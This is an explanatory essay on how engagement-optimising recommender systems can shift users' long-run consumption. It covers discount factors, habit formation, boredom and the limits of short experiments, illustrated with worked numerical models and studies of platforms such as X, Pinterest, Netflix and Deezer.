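# Long-Run Consumption Distortions from Engagement-Optimising Recommender Systems

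## Engagement, time horizons and what counts as a distortion

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a person will see next, such as posts in a social feed or films on a home screen, from a stock too large to look through. Engagement is the behaviour that a platform measures and tries to increase, such as clicks, watch time or return visits. Most large platforms order their feeds mainly by predicted engagement, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which followed a workshop with staff from seven of them.

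What people consume can change what they want. Someone who watches chess videos every evening for a month may end up wanting more chess than before, or may get sick of it and stop opening the app. A platform that takes such changes into account may serve different items from one that looks only at the next click. Models from economics and computer science differ on when optimising over time changes users in ways that their current responses do not predict, and on whether this is good or bad for them. Much of the disagreement arises because authors use a few terms differently.

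### How a recommender works

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its main feed. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces what happens when a user opens the feed. The system first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user doesn't follow. It then drops duplicates, posts older than 48 hours and posts the user has already seen. For each remaining post, a model predicts the probability of each of 15 kinds of engagement, such as likes, replies and reposts. The post's base score is the weighted sum of these probabilities. After adjustments and more filtering, the highest-scoring posts go into the feed along with advertisements. X (2026) gives the same formula for a newer version of the feed, with negative weights on reactions such as blocking the author.

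The weights affect which posts rank highest. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2023 file in which a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. With those weights, a post with a 20% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply scores 0.20 + 0.135 = 0.335. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.27 = 0.37, so it ranks higher despite being half as likely to be liked. X did not include its current weights in the release, so outsiders can see which responses the system predicts but not how much each one counts.

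The platform records each user's scrolls and taps and uses them to train the next version of the model. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment that observed this feedback loop on a short-video platform. The experiment studied a campaign of clips in which celebrities urged people to go to bed. For a randomly chosen group of users, the platform raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75%, and overall use by 2.18%. Some of the increase lasted for weeks after the platform removed the boost.

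Luo and colleagues argue that the system had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect their interest in it. The campaign supplied the missing data, and later recommendations included more celebrity content. Randomisation makes the rise in use hard to dispute. The retraining explanation, which rests on platform logs of what the feeds contained and how people responded, is less secure because a change in the users themselves could also outlast the boost.

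### Engagement and user utility

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) separate what people do from what they want, using the example of a party guest who eats nearly all the potato chips in a bowl. The guest may love chips, or might be grateful if somebody moved the bowl to another room. The host can't tell which from the bowl alone, so a kind host may make things worse by refilling it, though this would be much less of a worry with salad.

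Engagement measures how much people consume. User utility is how much they benefit by their own considered standard, which engagement may or may not track. One reason for a gap is present bias, the extra weight that people give to the immediate moment. Kleinberg and colleagues show that even a platform whose only goal is to make users happy can go wrong if it infers what they want from their behaviour. Greed could add to the problem.

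Some kinds of engagement are probably better evidence of user utility than others. Opening an app in the morning is more of a decision than watching whatever plays next, which is one reason platforms care about return visits. But people also return out of habits they would rather not have, so maximising return visits over a year does not necessarily maximise user utility.

### State, policy and discount factor

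To plan ahead, a platform needs a summary of the user's history, such as their habit, boredom or satisfaction, that determines how they respond now. Modellers call this summary the state. A policy is a rule that chooses what to recommend in each state. A myopic policy picks whatever brings the most engagement in the current period. A forward-looking policy also accounts for how today's recommendation changes the state, and so affects later engagement.

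How much "later on" counts depends on the discount factor, a number g between 0 and 1 by which the planner multiplies a payoff that comes one period later. If engagement is r₀ today, r₁ tomorrow and so on, the planner maximises

r₀ + g·r₁ + g²·r₂ + g³·r₃ + …

With g near zero the planner is short-sighted, and with g near one the future counts for almost as much as the present, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out. (Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which software finds by trial and error which actions raise such a sum.)

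Suppose one video holds a user for 10 minutes today and has no effect afterwards, while another holds the same user for 6 minutes today and brings them back for 6 more tomorrow. If g is the weight given to tomorrow's minutes, the first video is worth 10 and the second is worth 6 + 6g. The second is worth more when g is above 2/3. For example, it is worth 9 at g = 0.5 and 11.4 at g = 0.9.

As a planner becomes more patient, its choice can change and then change back. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a fork in which the right-hand branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. With discount factor g, the branch's value is 50g − 50g², which is 4.5 at g = 0.1, 12.5 at g = 0.5 and 4.5 at g = 0.9. The planner takes that branch only for intermediate values of g. A very patient planner gives the later loss almost as much weight as the earlier gain, so it makes the same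 choice as a very impatient one.

A discount factor g is easier to grasp as a length of time. If engagement is 1 in every period, the discounted sum is 1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g). The planner therefore values an endless stream as much as 1/(1 − g) undiscounted periods, a number *POMRL* (2022) calls the "effective planning horizon". *General Discounting versus Average Reward* offers a second measure, the number of initial periods that carry half the total weight, which is ln 2 / ln(1/g).

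| Discount factor g | Effective horizon, 1/(1 − g) | Periods that carry half the weight | Weight on a payoff 30 periods away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | about a billionth |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.74 |

The weight on future periods declines gradually and continues past the horizon. At g = 0.9, about 35% of the weight lies beyond the tenth period. The length of a period matters as much as g. A factor of 0.99 per day gives a horizon of about three months, while 0.99 per video might give one of less than a week.

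Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, formulate an objective of this kind for Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. The policy chooses the next image from the user's history, and the payoff in each period is 1 if the user comes back within a set time and 0 otherwise. The goal is to maximise the expected discounted sum of these payoffs. Because return visits are too rare and too delayed to train on, the live system instead rewards earlier behaviour correlated with returning, such as saving an image or exploring related ones. A platform's stated horizon can therefore be much longer than the one its software uses.

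### Three meanings of myopia

Writers on recommenders use the word "myopic" for at least three different failings, and arguments go astray when they slide from one to another.

A platform is myopic if it optimises only the current period. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) criticised most practical recommenders for "local, myopic optimization" that significantly reduces users' long-term utility. That was a fair description at the time, but *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025) reports that the industry has since focused more on keeping users over the long run, and the Pinterest system is an example. Whether a platform is myopic also depends on which of its objectives one examines. Cunningham and colleagues point out that "the platform maximises X" can refer to the ranking formula, to the one- or two-week experiments that decide whether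 a feature launches, to team goals over six to twelve months, or to the company's headline targets. A formula that uses only predictions of immediate responses can still serve a longer-term goal if engineers choose its weights to encourage return visits.

A user is myopic if they ignore the future consequences of their own choices. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) gives the user and the algorithm separate discount factors. Its model has two types of content, one more tempting and the other more rewarding for some users. If the tempting type holds attention for 10 minutes and the rewarding type for 5, a user has to turn down the tempting type more than half the time before the algorithm does better by recommending the rewarding one. Each time they refuse, they give up a little enjoyment now. In the model, only users who look far enough ahead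 find this worthwhile, and the algorithm shows the rest whatever best serves its own objective.

An analyst is myopic if they assume tastes are fixed and forecast consumption from current responses alone. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) note that many standard recommendation algorithms also treat preferences as constant, even though their recommendations change them. One example is matrix factorisation, which fills in the gaps in a fixed table of users' ratings.

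These failings can occur separately. Suppose a platform has g = 0.99 but models the user's tastes as fixed. In that model, today's recommendation has no effect on tomorrow's responses, so the platform maximises the discounted sum by choosing whatever gets the most engagement each day. Leaving aside the value of experimenting to learn what the user likes, the high g doesn't change what it recommends. Conversely, a platform that optimises only for the next click can still change people's tastes substantially, because tastes respond to what people watch whether or not anyone planned it.

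### Distorted compared with what?

A consumption distortion is a lasting gap between what users consume and some benchmark. The literature uses three benchmarks. The first is the myopic prediction, which is what users would consume if they kept responding as they do now. The second is the mix that would be best for users by their own considered standards. The third is what users would consume without the recommender, relying on search, subscriptions or a chronological feed.

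Two hypothetical people use a video platform that offers comedy clips and language lessons. The invented figures are the share of viewing time spent on lessons.

| | Actual share after a year | Myopic prediction | Best for the user | Without the recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 10% | 40% | 15% |
| Ben | 10% | 10% | 40% | 15% |

The platform kept offering Ana lessons, and she developed a taste for them. She now watches the mix she would choose on reflection, although it differs from the myopic prediction by 30 percentage points. Ben's viewing exactly matches the prediction from his first week but is 30 points away from what he would want for himself. An analyst who looked only for departures from the prediction would flag Ana's viewing as distorted but not Ben's.

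None of the three benchmarks is easy to measure. Platforms test the myopic prediction whenever they extrapolate from a short experiment, and it is more accurate than one might expect. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports on a gathering of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities, who largely agreed that short-run and long-run effects seldom have opposite signs. It cites an analysis of 200 Netflix tests in which the launch decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time.

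There are exceptions, several of which involve content quality. Facebook switched off some of its quality terms, including the one against clickbait, for a random group of users. Those users were more active by most measures after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% at three weeks but above the comparison group's at three months.

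The general agreement deserves some weight, since these people see far more experiments than they publish. But two months is a short time for a taste to form, and Sigerson and colleagues warn that systematic public evidence on longer periods is scarce. The outcomes they discuss are also mostly totals, such as daily active users, which can hold steady while the mix of content types changes completely.

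To estimate which mix is best for the user, researchers usually ask people. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, had 806 Twitter users rate tweets from their engagement-ranked feed and from a chronological one. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants approved 67% of the posts in feeds built from an interview about what they wanted, against 60% for the baseline, a real but modest gap. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) reports a starker contrast among young adults, whose self-arranged feeds were further from the engagement-maximising order than random feeds were. Such answers are closer to a considered standard than clicks are, but they cover only single posts or feeds,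 and someone like Ana might have rated the lessons poorly in her first week.

Platforms remove the ranking to measure how much people consume without the recommender. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell on average by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the following three months. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, cites earlier work that also found people consume more with personalised recommendations than without them.

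A chronological feed isn't a neutral benchmark, though. It favours whoever posts most often, and the test versions usually kept some quality filters. By that benchmark, the engagement ranking that Milli and colleagues examined was a distortion, because the ranked feed contained more hostility towards political opponents than the chronological one. But on Facebook, the chronological feed did worse than the ranked one on untrustworthy sources, raising their share of content by 70%.

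## Habit formation: how planning ahead reverses the one-period prediction

Habit is the simplest reason for consumption to drift away from the myopic prediction. The standard economic account of habit is Becker and Murphy's *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), which argues that even strong addictions can result from consistent planning by someone whose underlying preferences never change. They meant addictions to work, music, television and religion as well as to heroin and cigarettes.

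### A consumer who plans

In Becker and Murphy's model, using a good adds to a stock of "consumption capital", which fades over time. If c is consumption this period and a share d of the stock fades each period, then in discrete form

S(next) = (1 − d)·S + c.

A larger habit stock, built up through past consumption, raises the marginal value of the good, meaning the benefit of consuming a little more of it now. Someone who has heard a lot of opera gets more out of the next performance, and a regular smoker gets more relief from the next cigarette.

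Becker and Murphy call a good potentially addictive for a person if consuming more of it now leads that person to consume more of it later. A rising marginal value is necessary for this but not sufficient, because a patient person also counts what today's consumption will do to them. For such a person the full price of a cigarette is the shop price plus the value of the later damage. The full price of a night at the opera is the ticket minus the later enjoyment that it makes possible. With quadratic utility, addiction in this sense requires

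(ρ + 2d)·u_cS > −u_SS,

where ρ is the person's rate of impatience, u_cS is the amount by which the stock raises the marginal value of consumption, and −u_SS measures how fast extra stock becomes less beneficial or more harmful. For a completely myopic person ρ is infinite, so any positive u_cS is enough.

Patience therefore reduces consumption of harmful goods and increases consumption of beneficial ones, which is why Becker and Murphy expect drug addicts to be present-oriented and joggers to be future-oriented.

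Becker and Murphy's model can also have a tipping point. Above a certain stock, consumption keeps rising towards a high level, and below it consumption falls to zero. A temporary shock can move someone past this point permanently. Their example is a soldier who starts using heroin under the stress of war and builds up enough stock to keep using it after coming home.

Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, fitted a version of this model to viewing logs from two short-video datasets. They estimated how a user's response to a video depends on how long the user watches it and how much the user has already watched in the same session. In both datasets, earlier watching was associated with a stronger response to further watching, until users tired. This is consistent with a habit stock that lasts minutes, since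 a break of more than an hour started a new session. Sessions in which the recommendations happened to be good might produce the same pattern without any habit. The logs provide little evidence about tastes that build over months.

### The same stock with the platform as planner

Becker and Murphy's consumer weighs future benefits and harms to themselves. A platform that plans to maximise discounted engagement weighs only future engagement. The following model uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect of this difference.

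Each period, a video platform shows a new user either comedy clips (type A) or cricket highlights (type B). The user has never followed cricket, so their habit stock for cricket, s, which lies between 0 and 1, starts at 0.

- Serving A yields engagement of 1 and lets s fade by 10%.
- Serving B yields engagement of 0.6 + 0.8s and closes 10% of the gap between s and 1.

The 10% is a guess, but the rule is common. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) use it in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* to represent the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In their version, a user's tastes move a fixed fraction of the way towards whatever the platform shows, and they also set the fraction at 0.1 in simulations. They cite an experiment in which each extra viewing of a product's shape raised its rating by about 0.2 points on a seven-point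 scale. They don't claim that the rule will fit data from real recommenders well.

At s = 0, A yields 1 and B yields 0.6, so a myopic policy serves A. This leaves the stock at zero, so the choice is the same next period and the policy serves A forever, as a myopic analysis predicts.

Now suppose the platform serves B every period. After t servings the stock is 1 − 0.9^t, so engagement climbs from 0.6 towards 1.4.

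| Period | Habit stock s | Engagement from B | Running total, B | Running total, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 1.02 | 6.64 | 8 |
| 16 | 0.79 | 1.24 | 15.88 | 16 |
| 17 | 0.81 | 1.25 | 17.13 | 17 |

To compare the two plans for a platform with discount factor g, start with B's advantage over A in a single period, which is 0.8s − 0.4. It is negative while s is below one half and positive above that. B for ever is the better plan if the advantage is positive on average, with each period weighted by its discount. The discounted average of the stock is

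0.1g / (1 − g + 0.1g),

so B for ever wins when

0.8 × 0.1g / (1 − g + 0.1g) > 0.4.

Multiplying out gives 0.08g > 0.4 − 0.36g, or g > 1/1.1 (about 0.909), a threshold that corresponds to an effective horizon of 11 periods. At g = 0.95, the discounted total is 22.48 for B and 20 for A. At g = 0.85, it is 5.93 for B and 6.67 for A.

No mixture of the two types does better than the preferred option in this comparison. A planner who starts with A faces the same decision next period, because s is again 0. A planner who starts with B finds the next serving of B more attractive than the first, and so has no reason to switch to A.

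The slower a habit forms, the more patience is required. If the stock moves a fraction k of the way each period instead of a tenth, the threshold for g becomes 1/(1 + k). For a taste that forms at 2% a period, g must exceed about 0.98, which corresponds to an effective horizon of 51 periods, or about a year if a period is a week.

B's undiscounted total overtakes A's only in the 17th period, so comparing totals after 16 periods or fewer would favour A. After ten periods B's total is 12% lower, even though B has been ahead in each of the last three. An analyst might notice this lead by plotting engagement for each period, but not by comparing totals. The same concern arises for music because platforms usually run tests for weeks or months while tastes develop over years, as Knight points out in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*.

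### When the myopic choice is right

The gap between the two policies keeps growing. After n periods, the myopic policy trails the policy of choosing B for ever by roughly 0.4n − 8 units of engagement, or 32 units after 100 periods. Clerici, Laforgue and Cesa-Bianchi (2023), in *Linear Bandits with Memory*, prove more generally that a recommender that always picks the current best option can lose an amount proportional to the length of time it runs, even if it knows exactly how much each option would yield now.

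The myopic choice can still be optimal when use makes options more rewarding. If all options start at the same level and gain from use in the same way, picking today's favourite makes it more rewarding, so it remains the favourite tomorrow. The worked example does not meet this condition because cricket can still become more rewarding with use, but comedy cannot.

A myopic rule also does well if every type only loses appeal the more people use it. According to *Addressing the Long-term Impact of ML Decisions via Policy Regret* (2021), a recommender that repeats whatever did best last time loses at most a fixed amount in this case, however long it runs. This result doesn't cover boredom that wears off after a rest. The one-period prediction therefore goes wrong because types differ in how much they change the user, not because of habit alone.

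The user's viewing history also matters, much as it does for Becker and Murphy's soldier. At g = 0.85 the platform serves comedy to a newcomer, but the best plan switches permanently to B once s exceeds about 0.22, and three cricket videos from a friend would be enough for that. Even a fully myopic policy switches after seven, when s passes one half. Two users with the same underlying tastes can therefore receive entirely different feeds permanently because somebody sent one of them links for a week.

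At g = 0.95, by contrast, B for ever is the best plan from any starting stock, so the platform doesn't need to know how much the user likes cricket. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion in a different model, where tastes drift towards content that people see and like. Those dynamics favour policies that learn little about users' preferences and change them instead.

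Real platforms have less control than this, since they usually show several items and let the user pick. Agarwal and Brown (2023) model such menus in *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*. The user picks each item with a probability that depends on their memory of past choices, in which older choices count for less. Agarwal and Brown assume that appeal rises roughly in line with familiarity, and that memory is long but much shorter than the whole interaction. Under these conditions, they prove that a recommender can eventually do about as well as if it had picked almost any fixed mix of items for the user, so the menu slows the steering but doesn't prevent it.

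With menus, consumption can also drift without anyone planning ahead. Suppose the platform always offers one comedy clip and one cricket video, and the user picks each in proportion to its engagement. At first, cricket gets 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%, of choices. Each choice of cricket raises the stock, and cricket's share settles at around 50%. An analyst who extrapolated from the first day would underestimate cricket's long-run share by about 12.5 percentage points, even though the menu never changed.

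### A third type that is never the most engaging

We now add type C, videos that explain the rules of cricket. They yield engagement of only 0.4 at any stock, which is less than A or B ever yields, but each one closes half the gap between s and 1. One type can plausibly build the taste for another. Clerici and colleagues make a similar point about music, that listening to rock should also have some effect on a person's future interest in pop.

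A myopic policy never serves C, and a myopic analysis would suggest dropping it from the catalogue. The discounted totals suggest otherwise.

| Plan | Value at g = 0.95 | Value at g = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| A for ever | 20.00 | 6.67 |
| B for ever | 22.48 | 5.93 |
| C once, then B for ever | 24.38 | 6.89 |
| C twice, then B for ever | 24.81 | 6.87 |
| C three times, then B for ever | 24.56 | 6.50 |

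At g = 0.95 the best plan is C twice, then B for ever. The two explainers yield 0.4 and 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38, and they raise the stock to 0.75. From that stock, B for ever is worth 28 − 0.8 × 0.25/0.145 = 26.62. Discounted over the two-period delay, that is 0.95² × 26.62 = 24.03, so the whole plan is worth 24.81. A third explainer would close only an eighth of the original gap, too little to justify delaying B by another period.

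In that case, C gets the user to the same long-run viewing sooner, but at g = 0.85 it changes what they watch in the long run. With only A and B available, the platform would serve comedy for ever. With C in the catalogue, its best plan is to show one explainer, which the user barely watches, and then cricket for ever. Adding C lowers the threshold discount factor from 0.909 to about 0.824, which corresponds to a fall in the effective horizon from 11 periods to just under 6.

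A planner considers both the engagement a content type yields now and the state in which it leaves the user, whereas a myopic analysis uses only the immediate engagement. With more types, there are more combinations of these two properties, and some types can be worth serving only because of what they make possible later. The number of possible sequences over ten periods also rises, from 1,024 with two types to 59,049 with three, but the myopic prediction is the same single sequence in both cases.

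Adding types doesn't always increase the departure from the myopic prediction. If the platform added a type that always yielded 1.5, both policies would serve only that type. But adding a type that is never the most engaging leaves the myopic prediction unchanged and may make a better plan possible, so it can only add reasons to depart from that prediction.

### Acquired taste or harmful habit

So far the model describes what people watch, but not whether it benefits them. If the user's utility from B is 0.6 + 0.8s, the same as its engagement, cricket is an acquired taste, and someone who knows the players enjoys each match more. If utility is instead 0.6 − 0.3s, the user enjoys B less over time even while watching more of it, as might happen with videos of strangers quarrelling. Engagement is 0.6 + 0.8s in both cases, so the platform's logs are identical in every period.

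| | Engagement from B | Utility if an acquired taste | Utility if a harmful habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First period | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Long run | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| Discounted total at 0.95 | 22.48 | 22.48 | 8.07 |

If A gives utility of 1 each period, consuming A forever is worth 20 to a user with the same discount factor. A patient platform then helps the user who acquires a taste and badly harms the one who forms a bad habit. A platform with g = 0.85 that offers only A and B never introduces the first user to something they would have come to love, but it also keeps the second from forming the bad habit. Whether a longer horizon is good for users depends on a number that is not in the engagement data.

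Stigler and Becker drew this distinction before Becker and Murphy did, comparing music with heroin in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). Past listening makes each hour of music more rewarding, whereas past heroin use makes each dose less effective. A user who badly wants the euphoria may therefore take more heroin and still feel less euphoria. A platform that measures watch time likewise observes how much people watch, but not how rewarding they find it.

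The mathematical reason is that the pull of the next video and the effect of the habit on well-being are separate parts of the utility function. Suppose a user who ignores the future picks viewing time c to maximise

c·(0.6 + 0.8s) − c²/2 + m·s,

where m is how much the habit itself adds to or takes from their life. When they choose c, the term m·s is already fixed by what they watched before. The best choice is c = 0.6 + 0.8s whatever m is. At full stock they watch for 1.4 units of time and get utility of 0.98 if m = 0, or −0.02 if m = −1. No amount of data on c would reveal m.

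The responsiveness of demand to price looks like an unreliable test of whether an addictive good is harmful or beneficial, even for platforms that could vary something like a price, such as the number of advertisements. Stigler and Becker proposed the test, arguing that demand should respond little to price if the good is harmful and a lot if it is beneficial. But in Becker and Murphy's later model, a stronger addiction makes long-run demand more responsive to price in both cases. Evidence about m probably has to come from outside the engagement data, for example from asking people.

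### Users who see the habit coming

The users in these examples watch whatever the platform serves. One objection is that people know habits exist and can refuse to start one they expect to be harmful. Stigler and Becker noted that a person who anticipates the effects of heroin might never try it.

In the two-type model, a little resistance from the user is enough to change the platform's plan. Suppose the user always watches comedy but skips a fixed share of the cricket videos at random, and a skipped video yields no engagement and lets the stock fade by 10%. Each skip loses the platform engagement today and weakens the habit that would have raised engagement later. If the user accepts a share p of the cricket videos, B for ever is worth 12p + 10.48p² at g = 0.95. This drops below 20 once the user skips about one cricket video in twelve. Skipping one in five makes A the better plan however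 patient the platform is. Leaving the platform altogether would be a stronger threat.

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, study this kind of resistance with opinions in place of habits. A user's opinion lies between −1 and 1. Each click pulls it towards the recommended content, and it drifts back towards its original position when the user doesn't click. Suppose a user starts at −1 and the platform keeps recommending content at +1. With weights of 0.2 on the original opinion, 0.2 on the latest opinion and 0.6 on the content, a user who always clicks ends up at +0.5, while one who clicks less and less returns to −1. A user can also cut back on clicking only when the drift exceeds some tolerance, which keeps the long-run change within that limit.

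A user who resists gives up content that they would have enjoyed. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) finds that the better policy in the long run depends on how much the user cares about keeping their original opinion relative to consuming content. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove their main results only for a platform that repeats the same recommendation forever. A platform that planned ahead might respond to a wary user by approaching its target in smaller steps.

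Foresight also makes engagement more informative. A user who looks ahead takes m into account, because watching today adds to tomorrow's stock. They watch less of B if the habit is harmful and more if it is an acquired taste. For example, they might look up the rules of cricket before any algorithm suggests them. The logs would then differ between the two cases, but a platform would still have trouble interpreting them, since low engagement with B could mean either that users are wary of the habit or that they find B dull.

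Researchers disagree about how far people look ahead. Becker and Murphy point to smoking in the United States, where consumption per person was 34% lower 11 years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report on its dangers. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* argues that much of the later statistical support for their theory is "very fragile", but its own test also finds foresight, since cigarette consumption drops after a state announces a tax increase but before the increase takes effect.

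However, smokers have had decades of warnings and can know when a tax rise will take effect, whereas users can't see a recommender's plan, only the next video. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, report evidence that people pay little attention to habit formation in their social media use. Even people who think ahead may do so only at certain moments. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a forward-looking self decides whether to open the app, but an impulsive self can keep the session going. It seems safer to assume that foresight partly limits the platform's plan than that it protects most users.

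When users look ahead, a platform can gain by restricting its own future choices. Nakamura and Steinsson, in *Price Setting in Forward-Looking Customer Markets*, analyse firms whose customers form habits. Such a firm would like to promise low prices and then raise them once customers have formed the habit. Customers who foresee this are reluctant to buy, so the firm does better if it can commit to a stable price. By analogy, a wary user might accept cricket videos more readily from a platform that let them cap the number it served and could not later remove the cap.

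## Slow-forming taste and boredom: what a short horizon misses

In the cricket example, every match a user watches makes the next one more appealing. But real enthusiasm often fades, and most people have tired of a song by playing it too much. If enjoyment first rises with exposure and later falls, a platform with a short horizon can both recommend what people already like until they tire of it and stop recommending other things before people have had time to like them.

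### The inverted U

In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc described the mere-exposure effect behind the cricket example. Two years later Daniel Berlyne proposed a reason why the effect wears off. As people get used to a piece of music, they notice details they missed at first and enjoy it more, but tedium also builds up and eventually outweighs the benefit. A graph of enjoyment against exposure therefore looks like an upside-down U.

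Streaming data show a similar pattern. *Discovery Dynamics* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2022) studied 125,000 users of the music service Deezer who had each encountered at least one of 124 newly released songs 40 times within two months. The probability that a user listened for at least 30 seconds rose at first, peaked at around the 12th exposure and then declined. For 30 classic rock albums, which most users presumably knew already, it only declined.

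The rise is small, though. On the curve that Sguerra and colleagues fitted, which they note fits imperfectly, the probability rises by less than one percentage point before the peak and is down by about five points at the 40th exposure. The sample is also mostly fans, since few other people would encounter a song 40 times in two months. *Ex2Vec* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2023) included less devoted listeners, and those who encountered a new song only 5 to 16 times lost interest from the start.

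Reviews of earlier experiments mostly support the inverted U, with some exceptions. Sguerra and colleagues describe one review that fitted 268 curves and found an inverted U overall, but the opposite shape for sounds. Another review found that 50 of 57 studies of musical preference were compatible with the theory, though it counted studies that found only the rising or only the falling side as compatible. Berlyne also expected an inverted U for complexity, but Marin, Lampatz and colleagues write in *Berlyne Revisited* that converging evidence for this is still missing.

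The Deezer results concern single songs over a few months. The idea that people's taste for whole styles follows the same curve over years is an important further assumption.

### A favourite, a filler and an acquired taste

Knight makes that assumption in "Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste", published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026. The model adds staleness to Becker and Murphy's consumption capital. A curator, either a person or an algorithm, chooses what a listener hears to maximise engagement. Knight studies one curator that accounts for familiarity but plans over too short a period, and another that wrongly treats engagement as a fixed quality of the content.

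An example with invented numbers, much simpler than Knight's model, shows how each goes wrong. A listener can hear rock, hip-hop or easy listening. Familiarity with a style, s, lies between 0 and 1 and builds and fades much like a habit stock. Each week it moves 1% of the way towards that style's share of the week's listening, so a style that always gets half the plays ends up with s = 0.5. Rock and hip-hop are equally good, and each gives enjoyment of

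0.4 + 2.4·s·(1 − s),

which is 0.4 for a stranger to the style, 1.0 at s = 0.5 and 0.4 again at s = 1. Easy listening always gives 0.6. Engagement equals enjoyment throughout, so nothing that follows is due to a gap between engagement and user utility.

The listener starts with s = 0.5 for rock and has never heard hip-hop. A curator that always plays the current favourite at first plays only rock. Enjoyment of rock falls from 1.0 to 0.6 over a little more than three years, until it is no better than easy listening. The curator then switches between the two, because a week of easy listening makes rock slightly fresher, so the curator returns to rock until it is stale again.

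| Long-run mix | Average enjoyment |
|---|---|
| 91% rock, 9% easy listening (always the current favourite) | 0.60 |
| 62% rock, 38% easy listening (the best mix without hip-hop) | 0.83 |
| 50% rock, 50% hip-hop (the best mix of all) | 1.00 |

Knight calls this kind of alternation "straddling" (Dolan, 2026, *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*). The curator overplays a good item until the listener is sick of it, and plays a weak one just often enough to confirm that it is weak. In the example, the listener ends up no happier than if rock music didn't exist.

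### The curator that understands but can't wait

If the curator knew the formula above, it could start splitting the week equally between rock and hip-hop. In the first week, average enjoyment would drop from 0.6 to 0.5, because hip-hop gives a newcomer only 0.4. The average would pass 0.6 in the 13th week and approach 1.0 over the following years. Total enjoyment since the change would not catch up with the total under the old plan until the 25th week, so comparing totals too early would favour the worse plan, as it did with cricket.

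A curator comparing these two plans by discounted enjoyment would choose the split if its weekly discount factor were above about 0.926 (an effective horizon of 14 weeks). In warning about short tests of slow-forming tastes, Knight says that real platforms use shorter horizons than such plans require.

His main illustration is hip-hop itself. Listeners in 1978 were used to disco and funk, so an early test would have found low engagement, and an algorithm controlling all music discovery would have dropped the genre. That seems plausible, but as Knight also recounts, human gatekeepers did little better. Black radio stations were reluctant to play hip-hop for years after its first commercial hit. The genre grew at block parties, and listeners today also hear music that no recommender chose for them. The model describes a curator that controls all of a listener's exposure, so it probably overstates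 how thoroughly one platform could suppress a style.

Some unfamiliar content also increases engagement immediately. In *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?*, Li and Tuzhilin (2026) built a measure of how curious an item will make a user. It rises and then falls as the item gets further from what the user knows, and the peak depends on how much the user has already consumed near that item. When a large video platform in Asia added the measure to its ranking, clicks, views and time spent rose compared with the existing system. The gains were larger for users with longer viewing histories.

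This weakens the claim that engagement-driven platforms must stick to the familiar. However, Li and Tuzhilin assume that people feel no curiosity about an item when they know nothing related to it, so their method would lead a rock fan towards hip-hop only through records that share something with rock. If such records exist, even a fairly impatient platform might introduce the fan to hip-hop in small steps, much as the explainer videos led to cricket. A style without such linking records still needs a curator that is willing to lose engagement for a while.

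### The curator that is always right

Now suppose the curator treats each style as having a fixed quality, which it estimates from engagement. After a few years, it has recorded 0.6 for both rock and easy listening, and 0.4 for hip-hop, which it tried once. All three numbers are correct and will stay correct as long as the curator continues as before. If it tries hip-hop for another day, it will get 0.4 again. Even a week of nothing but hip-hop would raise the figure only to 0.42.

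Knight calls this a self-confirming equilibrium. The curator's beliefs are wrong, but its choices never produce the data that would expose them. To get that data, it would have to stop playing rock for months, or play hip-hop for months, and its beliefs give it no reason to do either. Making the curator more patient doesn't help, just as it doesn't help any planner that treats tastes as fixed.

The belief that quality is fixed also explains why exploration stops. Under that belief, trying an unpopular style is worthwhile only while the curator is unsure how good it is. Once repeated trials have made the curator confident that hip-hop gives 0.4 and rock 0.6, another trial of hip-hop looks like a pure loss. Dolan reports that in Knight's proofs the rate of exploration eventually falls to zero. That would be sensible if the curator were measuring something like the length of a song, but when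 tastes grow, the first measurement is a poor guide to the hundredth.

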